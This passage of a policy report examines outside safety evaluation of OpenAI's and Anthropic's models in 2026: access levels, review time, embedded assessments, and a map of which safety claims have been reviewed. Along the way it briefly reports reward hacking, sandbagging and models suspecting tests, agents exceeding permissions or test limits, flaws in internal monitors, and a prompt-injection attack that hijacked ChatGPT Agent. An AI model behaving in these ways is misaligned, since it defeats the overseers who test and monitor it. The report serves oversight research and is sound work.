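- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The agreement limits Apollo to particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If Apollo finds no subversion in internal use, that result will cover only those models and periods.

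METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledges that this review is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce could find that the tests are good without learning much about whether a particular model is safe.

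In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz points out that none of the four evaluators working with OpenAI will check whether it follows its own safety practices and commitments. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving training, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. All four evaluators could do excellent work and still leave OpenAI's conduct unexamined, because examining it is not part of what they agreed to do.

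### The form of the review

The same claim can call for different kinds of outside work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms.

In independent testing, outside teams apply their own methods to an early version of the model. For GPT-5, they tested long autonomous work, deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory experiments. This approach suits evaluators who already have a good test and the means to run it. Its great advantage is that they may catch a problem the developer's method cannot detect.

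In a methodology review, outsiders examine the developer's experiments instead of running their own. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download and modify. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could train the model further until it reached "High" capability in biology or cyberattacks, a threshold in the company's safety rules. The company ran this worst-case training itself because few organisations outside the major developers have the computing infrastructure and expertise to do it.

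Over several weeks, OpenAI gave the reviewers records of test runs and details of the training method, and collected their recommendations. It changed the final training process as a result. It also published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

A methodology review makes sense when an outsider's version of the experiment would be much weaker than the developer's. For gpt-oss, an evaluator with too little computing power might have failed to make the model dangerous and drawn a falsely reassuring conclusion. But the reviewers depend on the developer's records and cannot know what a very different experiment would have found. If a capable evaluator could run its own test, a developer that offers only a methodology review gets weaker evidence than that test would provide.

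In the third form, subject experts try the model on realistic problems from their own field and record their judgements in a survey. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel to devise biological scenarios and work through them with a helpful-only model. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. This form suits questions about practical usefulness that a fixed test may miss. For instance, the experts could tell detailed, step-by-step help from a vague summary. However, experts can only estimate what a novice could do with the answers. An uplift study with novices measures this directly but takes much longer.

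### The version of the model

The developer decides which versions of a model to hand over, and evaluators can only request the ones they want. By default, OpenAI provides models that are ready or intended for public use, and it offers versions with fewer safeguards when it agrees that a test needs them. In its published principles, SecureBio says it requests versions as close as possible to the one the public will use, as well as versions without safety filters or safety training.

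SecureBio's review of a later model shows why an evaluator needs to test a model both with and without its outer filters. One test in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) measures whether a model will help someone get around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With all its safeguards on, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request. SecureBio also tested a version with the outer biological filters switched off, which left only the model's own training to make it refuse. This version refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions.

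Reviewers who tested only the finished product would have found nothing wrong. The weakness still mattered because an attacker might get past the filters, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters.

Testing an early version has the opposite weakness, because the developer may change the model before release. SecureBio worked with several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported its main results for a "representative launch candidate" (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, along with a version without the usual safeguards, which OpenAI calls "railfree". Early access to a rough version, followed by a short check of the final one, would give evaluators more time without leaving them to guess about the released model.

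### The depth of access

Even with the right version of the model, an evaluator may be able to do little more than type questions and read answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

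With "black-box" access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the chain of thought. They may also get a helpful-only version of the model or be able to switch off filters. "Grey-box" access lets them train the model further on their own data and see the probability it gives to each possible next word. With "white-box" access, they can also study and change the model's internal activity while it runs, and train it towards a goal they choose.

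The information covers training data, the set-up in which people will use the model, the developer's own tests, and the safeguards. A developer may give a full report on each or only a brief assurance. For example, OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful, but it did not let METR check how OpenAI had obtained those results.

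Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including chain of thought, helpful-only versions and control of filters | Outline of training topics; system prompt; assurances about internal tests; details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance that there are no obvious weaknesses |
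| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training and word probabilities | Methods of internal tests; settings and tools used in deployment | At least 20 business days | More reliable estimates of ability, and stronger tests of specific safeguards |
| AL3 | White-box, including internal activity and full access to filters | Detailed contents of training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimates, with a check on the developer's own results |

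The authors suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They believe the levels match the different standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice, though the code can be read in other ways.

Deeper access matters most when an evaluator finds nothing. If a model fails a dangerous biology task, it may lack the knowledge, its safety training may be holding it back, or it may be failing on purpose (sandbagging). A black-box evaluator can read the chain of thought for clues and try a helpful-only version. A grey-box evaluator can also train the model on similar tasks and see whether the ability appears. Some faults, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves), are very hard to find with prompts alone because nobody can try every possible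 input. A full description of the training data does not solve this problem.

Extra information is also of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read it. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer can partly make up for a short review with richer information or deeper model access, because seeing word probabilities, for example, reduces the number of runs an evaluator needs. But they do not think one part of access can fully replace another.

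Recent pre-release reviews have been modest by the standard of these levels. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the two versions already mentioned, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. The model access on that list corresponds to AL1. SecureBio's four-day review of GPT-6 Astra fell short of AL1 on time alone. The authors nevertheless consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI may be an early exception, because it will involve the internal activity of models.

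A developer can also give different evaluators different access to the same model. METR could read Sol's raw chain of thought, for example, but Apollo could not. OpenAI says it bases access for embedded evaluators on "what each evaluation needs", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This rule is sensible if the evaluator has a say in what it needs, but a developer that decides alone can rule out a line of inquiry before the evaluator can pursue it.

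Apollo's embedded team will have much more access than in an ordinary pre-release review. It will see relevant code, data and training-run results, including the available reasoning and the rewards the model received, and it can query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may find this promise hard to check, because it will not see what OpenAI withholds.

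### The time allowed

The release date usually determines how long a review can last. For GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received only four business days (six calendar days). According to AEF-1, an evaluation often needs 20 business days, five times what SecureBio received.

NPR reports that SecureBio cut the scope but not which tests it dropped. If SecureBio left out a repeat of a test it had already run, its estimates became less certain, but if it left out a whole subject, OpenAI may have released Astra without any outside check on that subject. A developer could avoid this doubt by publishing the list of planned tests alongside the list of completed ones.

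SecureBio's other reviews for OpenAI in 2026 varied in length. It had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from April 2 to April 9. Its work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 weekdays, from first access on October 26 to the final report on November 13, four days before the public release. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on the fifth day and received updated versions a week later. With four or five days in total, it could have found the weakness in the model's refusals but would have had little chance to test the updated versions.

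Evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days before a release to find staff, prepare and run their tests, and write up the results. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research expects the shortage of time to get worse.

Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators in a one-to-three-week review will find mostly obvious weaknesses. In that time, evaluators can use existing tests and basic attacks, but usually can't design a new method, adapt an old one to the model or rerun a test that went wrong. They could easily miss a dangerous ability that shows up only with a specially built harness. Short reviews can also exaggerate a risk, because evaluators have less chance to discover that a surprising result came from a faulty test.

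The problem extends beyond tests before release. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, first had two days to investigate at OpenAI's offices. Later invitations brought the total to six days, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The researchers had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

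Embedded evaluations give evaluators more time. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months at OpenAI, while Transluce has a six-week pilot, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks, with broader access, in early 2027. But a longer stay does not guarantee a thorough review, because an embedded team usually has far more material to examine.

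### What the evaluator should disclose

Readers can judge a result only if they know the terms behind it. OpenAI's playbook recommends that reports on frontier models disclose six things, as far as security and confidentiality allow:

- **Claim:** whether the evaluation compares models, estimates the most a model can do or tests safeguards.
- **Content:** enough about the tasks to show which skills or failures they measure.
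- **System:** the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards.
- **Budget:** the number of steps, tokens and attempts, the running time and the cost, including the expected cost of each success where relevant.
- **Methods:** how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, and how closely the test matches the broader claim.
- **Validity checks:** how they looked for anything that could distort the result, and what they did about confirmed cases.

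The last item can greatly change a result. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the apparent successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Evaluators should also check whether the model refused tasks, had seen the answers in training or was given impossible tasks.

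Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, is harder to rule out. Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests it was not sandbagging. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. Apollo published both findings, so readers can see why the correct answers are weaker evidence than they first appeared.

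OpenAI's list covers how the test ran but does not explicitly include how many days of access the evaluator had, what it requested and did not get, or which tests it dropped. SecureBio's principles go further on access, stating that the organisation publishes its access window and says so if it considers its access inadequate.

### Contact with staff

Some of the most useful information about a model never appears in a test report. An engineer may know that a monitor failed last month, or that a team changed a test after a bad result. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees "help you find your blind spots".

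OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that embedded evaluators would have "employee-like access". The November agreements allow less. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Von Arx, only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read Slack, the chat system where staff discuss their daily work.

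These limits affect what an evaluator can discover as well as what it can confirm. Pre-approved staff can answer the questions Apollo thinks to ask. But an employee with a concern Apollo hasn't anticipated may keep quiet because the company will know about the conversation. Without the chat records, evaluators also cannot see whether staff were worried about a problem before the company wrote its official account.

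Under a further restriction, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections, but it gives the company considerable control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

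OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

OpenAI's treatment of its own staff made critics less willing to accept these assurances. In October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the investigators. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that the researchers had inappropriately shared information during an outside collaboration on safety.

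The three researchers say they fear OpenAI is retreating from its promise, and that the new terms make it easy for the company to hide things. Korbak called Altman's statement an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni said outside evaluators were negotiating for small improvements in access the week Balesni left. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and "nobody had a good answer".

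The researchers may have broken a rule on confidential information, and OpenAI may also be offering evaluators less than it promised. Mowshowitz does not judge whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could discourage other employees from speaking to outsiders. A written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator, with protection for those who follow it, would make employees less afraid to speak and real breaches easier to identify.

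### Why developers limit access

Developers have real secrets to protect. With grey-box access, an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities it assigns to words. White-box access makes it easier to copy parts of the model.

Security is a stronger reason for caution. A helpful-only model could assist a criminal, and a detailed description of a filter could help an attacker get around it. Tests can also go wrong without anyone intending harm. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. Evaluators sometimes lower the safeguards for such tests to measure a model's full ability, so they need particularly secure places to run them.

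Customers' data needs separate protection. Records of how people use a model may contain private or commercially sensitive material, and staff may discuss customers in internal chat. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, information about its customers is confidential. Even the signatories of the September 2026 open letter accept an exception for customer information.

Finally, supervising outside reviewers takes staff time. Staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and remove sensitive details from documents, often in the busy weeks before a release. A longer review may also delay the release.

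Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks without restricting evaluators' access. Evaluators can study a model on the developer's own servers, so its weights never leave the company. Their accounts can expire automatically and log every file the evaluators open. They can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room, and one staff member can coordinate their requests. Banks, drug makers and other regulated businesses already use similar controls.

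OpenAI's embedded evaluators will work in a secure environment on its premises, which weakens the case for keeping relevant documents from them. They will still remember what they read after they leave, so there is still a reason to withhold design details from people who also work for a competitor. Protecting trade secrets is a much weaker reason for giving an evaluator four days instead of twenty, because an evaluator with black-box access sees the same kind of material on the twentieth day as on the fourth. A longer review mainly requires the developer to start the review earlier or release the model later.

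## Mapping what the separate reviews cover together

A developer that commissions six reviews gets six reports, each about its own subject. To learn what the six cover together, someone has to go through the developer's safety claims one by one and look for a review that examined each, which produces a coverage map. Outsiders can draw this map from public documents, but the developer could draw a much better one because only the developer knows the full terms of every review.

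### How to draw a coverage map

Each row of the map is a safety claim. According to Constantin, OpenAI defines this as a specific assertion about a model's safety that can be tested with evidence. A good claim also includes the risks and circumstances it applies to, its assumptions and the conditions under which it no longer holds. If the developer has published a safety case, the mapper can take the claims from there. Otherwise, the mapper has to take them from the system card, the company's safety rules and its public promises.

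A map that starts from the evaluators' scopes cannot show a gap, because every row has a reviewer from the outset. It is easier to make, though, since many evaluators publish their scopes.

1. List the claims the developer relies on when it trains, uses or releases a model. Split a claim if its parts need different evidence.
2. For each claim, record the evaluator, the model version, the configuration (which safeguards and tools were on), the access, the dates and what the evaluator may publish.
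3. Before leaving a row empty, look for testing outside the set, such as work by government institutes or specialist firms on recent models.
4. Give each claim one of the four states below.
5. Date the map, and redraw it when the model changes or an evaluator reports.

The states are:

- *Tested independently*: an evaluator designed and ran its own test of the claim.
- *Checked on the developer's evidence*: an evaluator judged the claim from tests or records that the developer supplied, as the outside reviewers of gpt-oss did in 2025.
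- *Partly examined*: the review leaves out models, periods or other matters that the claim covers.
- *Unexamined*: no external review of the claim has come to light.

If two states fit, the mapper should choose the one lower on the list. The state records only who did the work and how much of the claim they covered, so the mapper needs to note separately how convincing the result was. For example, Apollo ran its own tests on GPT-6 Astra but considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence because the model so often suspected it was being tested.

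Splitting claims matters most where a test stands in for real use. OpenAI compared how its models treated warnings in tests and in everyday work. Models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in everyday work than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in practice, so the tests were useful for ranking models. They were less useful for predicting how often a model would misbehave. The claims "the model does not undermine its developer in tests" and "the model has not undermined its developer at work" therefore need separate rows.

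### The terms of OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI's embedded assessments of November 2026 are a good example because the company and its evaluators published many of the terms. The table lists the main ones.

| Evaluator | Models | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Selected public and unreleased models, with checkpoints from training | Training data, test results, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence |
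| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Findings, under terms agreed with OpenAI |
| Transluce | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Results on released models only |
| Goodfire | Models in training | The models' internal activity | Some lessons; the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

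Apollo will examine its four claims about subversion in two stages, according to the blog thezvi. One report will cover what training rewarded. The other will cover tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Both will list the questions Apollo could not assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

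METR has two pieces of work, and only the first, an alignment assessment, has a settled scope. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. It had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face incident as an example. As of mid-November, the two organisations had agreed only in principle on the second piece, a review of OpenAI's monitors that would be broader than an exercise they ran earlier in the year.

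Transluce set out its terms in the most detail. Its staff take no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing, devices and workspace for six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on every request for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee.

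Goodfire's work is the hardest to map because the company has no announced claim to confirm or reject. Its researchers will watch training runs and help OpenAI find and fix unwanted behaviour, which may make the models safer. Goodfire's prior relationship with OpenAI was also unusual. According to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

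Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and objected to an attempt to sway decisions during the talks. Chen said that evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reported that neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so the limit remains unclear.

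### A map of OpenAI's external reviews

The map below is reconstructed from public announcements and from reviews of recent models, as of December 5, 2026. Neither OpenAI nor its evaluators have issued or approved it. The first four claims are the ones Apollo will assess. The others come from OpenAI's system cards, its September priorities for outside evaluators, and the subjects of the other reviews.

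"Embedded" marks the assessments OpenAI announced in November. These are still under way, so their states show what the evaluators will have examined if the work goes as announced. The map also treats GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as one model, which makes coverage look better than it is. A developer's own map should give them separate rows.

| | Claim | Evaluator | Main limit | State |
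|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training did not reward subversion | Apollo (embedded) | Agreed models and periods | Partly examined |
| 2 | Demanding tests do not bring out subversion | Apollo and UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra; Apollo (embedded) | The model often suspected a test | Tested independently |
| 3 | Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Apollo (embedded) | Agreed models and periods | Partly examined |
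| 4 | OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion | UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra; Apollo (embedded) | UK AISI did not finish its monitoring tests | Partly examined |
| 5 | OpenAI's tests have not missed other serious misbehaviour | METR (embedded) | One training run | Partly examined |
| 6 | Monitors catch misbehaving agents inside OpenAI | METR and Redwood, summer 2026 | The system as it stood on July 21 | Partly examined |
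| 7 | OpenAI's alignment tests are good and broad enough | Transluce (embedded) | OpenAI controls which tests Transluce sees | Checked on the developer's evidence |
| 8 | Safeguards stop dangerous help with biology | SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra | Three weeks of testing | Tested independently |
| 9 | OpenAI has judged the model's hacking ability correctly | Irregular on GPT-6 Astra | Results are a lower bound | Tested independently |
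| 10 | Safeguards resist jailbreaks | Four private firms on GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own severity criteria | Tested independently |
| 11 | Products built on the models resist attack | Gray Swan on GPT-6 Astra; CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | One whole product, in 2025 | Partly examined |
| 12 | Internal agents cannot exceed their permissions | METR and Redwood, summer 2026 | A finding from a review of monitoring | Partly examined |
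| 13 | Outsiders cannot steal the models | Security reviews reported in December 2026 | Reviewers and scope unclear | Partly examined |
| 14 | Test results properly inform release decisions | Transluce, planned for 2027 | Work not begun | Unexamined |
| 15 | OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments | None | | Unexamined |

Outsiders have tested four of the fifteen claims independently and are checking one on OpenAI's evidence. Eight are partly examined and two unexamined.

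A map of the November assessments alone would have nine empty rows. Government institutes, specialist firms and the summer review by METR and Redwood at least partly fill seven of them. OpenAI intended the embedded work to focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so it would be unfair to criticise that work for leaving out biology, which SecureBio had just tested.

Apparently empty rows need a second look. In row 13, for example, none of OpenAI's named evaluators is assigned to check its defences against theft. But according to EconoTimes, the Financial Times reported in early December that security reviews had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems highly vulnerable to state hackers, so someone has evidently examined those defences. If the reviewers were OpenAI's own staff, the row should be marked unexamined again.

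Row 7 is also borderline. Because Transluce will see only a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, the claim could count as only partly examined under a stricter standard. Transluce can also run some of its own tests on the models, which may give it evidence beyond what OpenAI supplies.

If Meinke has described OpenAI's position accurately, only row 3 would change state. Apollo would not examine internal use, so that row would become unexamined and the number of unexamined claims would rise to three. Rows 2 and 4 would keep their states because of the earlier work on GPT-6 Astra, but would lose the deeper examination that Apollo had planned. The reviews can therefore lose a lot of depth without the count reflecting it. Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

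Three of the four independently tested claims concern what outside users can do with a model, which an evaluator can test in a few days through an ordinary connection to it. Claims about training, internal use and the company's decisions are mostly in the two lower states. That fits the observation in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) that most outside evaluators have tested checkpoints remotely and never seen the systems in which developers use them.

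### Six kinds of gap

A row can be empty or weak for different reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The examples below come mainly from OpenAI because it has published the most about its recent reviews.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents may do, and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's November assessments include alignment and may later include monitoring. None of the announced scopes includes the limits on what agents may do.

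The only entry in row 12 is evidence that this risk is real. During their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood found a potential way for the company's Codex coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported.

The best way to find such risks is to compare the map with lists that others have drawn up, such as OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI says the system cards for its GPT-6.2 models cover five kinds of alignment failure, including agents that carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. No outside evaluator has announced that last kind as a subject, although METR could choose to pursue it within the training run it is studying.

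Reviews can leave a version of a model or a stage of its use untested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company allowed limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks, and suspended access after the model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI then built new tests from the failures. An external review just before public release would have come too late to prevent these failures, because they happened during internal use.

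Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same argument about the Hugging Face incident, which began long before any final checkpoint existed. A model still in internal use could also tamper with its successor's training. A map should therefore show the stage (training, internal use or public release) as well as the version.

Separate reviews can leave some configurations untested, and the same model can behave safely in one set-up and unsafely in another. SecureBio found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra only when it switched off the outer biological filters. In other cases, evaluators test a model thoroughly but nobody attacks the product that contains it.

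In July 2025, the American institute CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which lets a model operate a computer on a user's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). CAISI first thought that other parts of the product would stop attackers from using the flaws. It then combined them with a prompt attack that hijacks the agent, and the whole sequence worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The case shows how much testing the whole product can add, because a test of the model alone would have missed the software flaws and an ordinary software test might have dismissed them as harmless.

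Apollo and METR could each do their own review well without anyone finding out whether OpenAI's monitors catch subversion. Apollo will look for subversion in OpenAI's internal records, including behaviour the monitors have flagged. If it finds none, its confidence in that result will depend partly on how much the monitors miss. Apollo might reasonably leave that question to METR, whose second assessment is about monitors. But METR and OpenAI have not agreed on the scope of that assessment, and METR might concentrate on ordinary misbehaviour because Apollo is handling subversion.

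There is no evidence that this has happened at OpenAI, and Apollo's claim about detection should address some of the same issues. Whoever maps the reviews can reduce the risk by recording the assumptions behind each one and checking whether another review tests them. OpenAI could also let the evaluators compare their plans before they start, which would take little effort and expose the problem early.

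**Whether the company keeps its own commitments.** A safety case depends on what people do as well as how the model behaves. OpenAI, for instance, tracks signs of misalignment during training and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. An outsider can test the monitor that detects those signs and still not know whether staff acted on them.

According to Constantin, OpenAI's September priorities for outside evaluators include checking whether the team actually followed the conditions of a safety case. None of the November assessments includes this check, so the empty row 15 is a gap by OpenAI's own standard, although the company could still fill it in a later phase.

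Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about that model. Its public report will therefore cover only released models. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings.

This is a real examination for the committee, but a public map should show that the row might as well be empty for everyone else. Partial restrictions can have a similar effect. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) points out that OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes, which may make it difficult for other researchers to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. Apollo can at least describe the effect of a redaction, which METR and Redwood could not do after their summer review.

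### A first phase or a retreat

People who agree on these gaps interpret them differently. On the favourable reading, OpenAI has made a reasonable start on something new. It chose respected evaluators, and thezvi credits the company for doing so voluntarily. Outsiders will see training records and unreleased models that few have seen before, and METR can set its own priorities within its run. Nathan Calvin criticises the narrow scope but considers the four projects reasonable collaborations if better-designed evaluations follow.

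OpenAI also plans to give Transluce more models and deeper access to its alignment tests in early 2027, along with information on how test results affect release decisions. That would fill row 14. A company that tries several arrangements on a small scale may learn which ones work before it commits to them.

The unfavourable reading starts from Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". The November announcement did not mention it and referred instead to OpenAI's White House commitments, which included independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi finds it plausible that the pilots meet those commitments, but takes the omission as a sign that OpenAI is backing away from Altman's promise. ITPro also sees the assessments as less voluntary, since they followed political pressure after the summer's incidents.

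METR had proposed fuller access in October. According to Mother Jones, it wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code and the company's simulation tools, as an employee studying the same questions.

The critics are right about the terms of access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to employee-level access, even though it had an incentive to describe its own project favorably. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI intends to stop at this level of access, because a pilot that leads to wider access looks the same in its first month as one that replaces it.

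Some evidence should arrive soon, including whether OpenAI and METR agree on a broader review of the monitors. Transluce's list of requests and refusals will show how OpenAI responds when an evaluator asks for more, and the early 2027 assessment will show whether the promised expansion took place. The dispute with Apollo is an early bad sign, but without a specific refused request it is hard to tell a broken agreement from a difficult negotiation.

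### Anthropic's set of reviews

Anthropic has fewer embedded evaluators with published terms, but their tasks reach further into the company's conduct.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company keep its safety commitments? | No evaluator | Part of Accenture's task |
| Do monitors catch misbehaving internal agents? | METR and Redwood, summer 2026; a further METR review not yet settled | METR, March 2026, some of the systems |
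| How far is AI speeding up the company's own research? | Not in any of the four embedded scopes | METR, November 2026 |
| How long will embedded evaluators stay? | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce | An ongoing arrangement |

METR began working inside Anthropic before the September promises. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The exercise was small, and a map of what the reviews cover would still show the claim that Anthropic's monitors work as only partly examined.

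The team of six that METR placed at Anthropic in October has a wider task. A team that reads widely in the company's records may find a problem that nobody thought to include in the announced scope of any review. But the wider task also makes the team's coverage harder to map, because a team with "access to incident reports" may not have read them. Readers will need METR to list what it examined.

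In November, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration of the company's research. METR used the company's own data and interviews with its staff, so the report's claim counts as "checked on the developer's evidence", and it failed the check. Evidence supplied by a developer can therefore expose an error if the evaluator sees enough of it and can publish the result. OpenAI's November set has no equivalent check on the company's public statements.

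Anthropic's set is not better in every respect, however. Accenture's commercial ties to the company weaken the set's coverage of safety commitments, where independence matters most. Apollo's four claims about subversion are also more precise than anything in Anthropic's announcement about Accenture. The announcement leaves open what the evaluators will see and how they will report, and without a precise scope it is hard to tell whether an evaluator has finished the job.

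Anthropic also keeps adding commitments that someone outside the company could check. EconoTimes reported that in early December the company introduced a 14-day interval before it uses newly trained frontier models for research, and postponed its next large training run until at least January 2027. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could check commitments of this kind, since they can see when a run starts and when staff begin to use the resulting model.

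### METR's review of four companies and the record of other developers

A map for one company cannot show whether its gaps are normal for the industry. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered four companies in one review. An evaluator that examines several developers can ask each the same question and notice when one has no good answer. It can also publish a problem common to all of them without singling out the company that was most open about it. Four separate evaluators would find this difficult if they used different tests and worked under different terms.

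Apollo Research, citing the METR report, says many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Examples include whether all internal use is monitored and how a company responds to worrying behaviour. Ordinary testing before release does not cover either of these.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares developers across the industry in its AI Safety Index. The index's 2025 indicator on testing before release lists the outside bodies that tested each company's models. The list is a good starting point for the evaluator column of a map, but it provides much less information about which claims those bodies examined. A company with nine evaluators may still have asked none of them to examine internal use.

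The newer edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied use of external testing. Anthropic has the highest overall grade and leads the other five areas. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral came last. Mistral (France), xAI (United States) and DeepSeek (China) all received failing grades, so weak safety practice occurs in more than one country.

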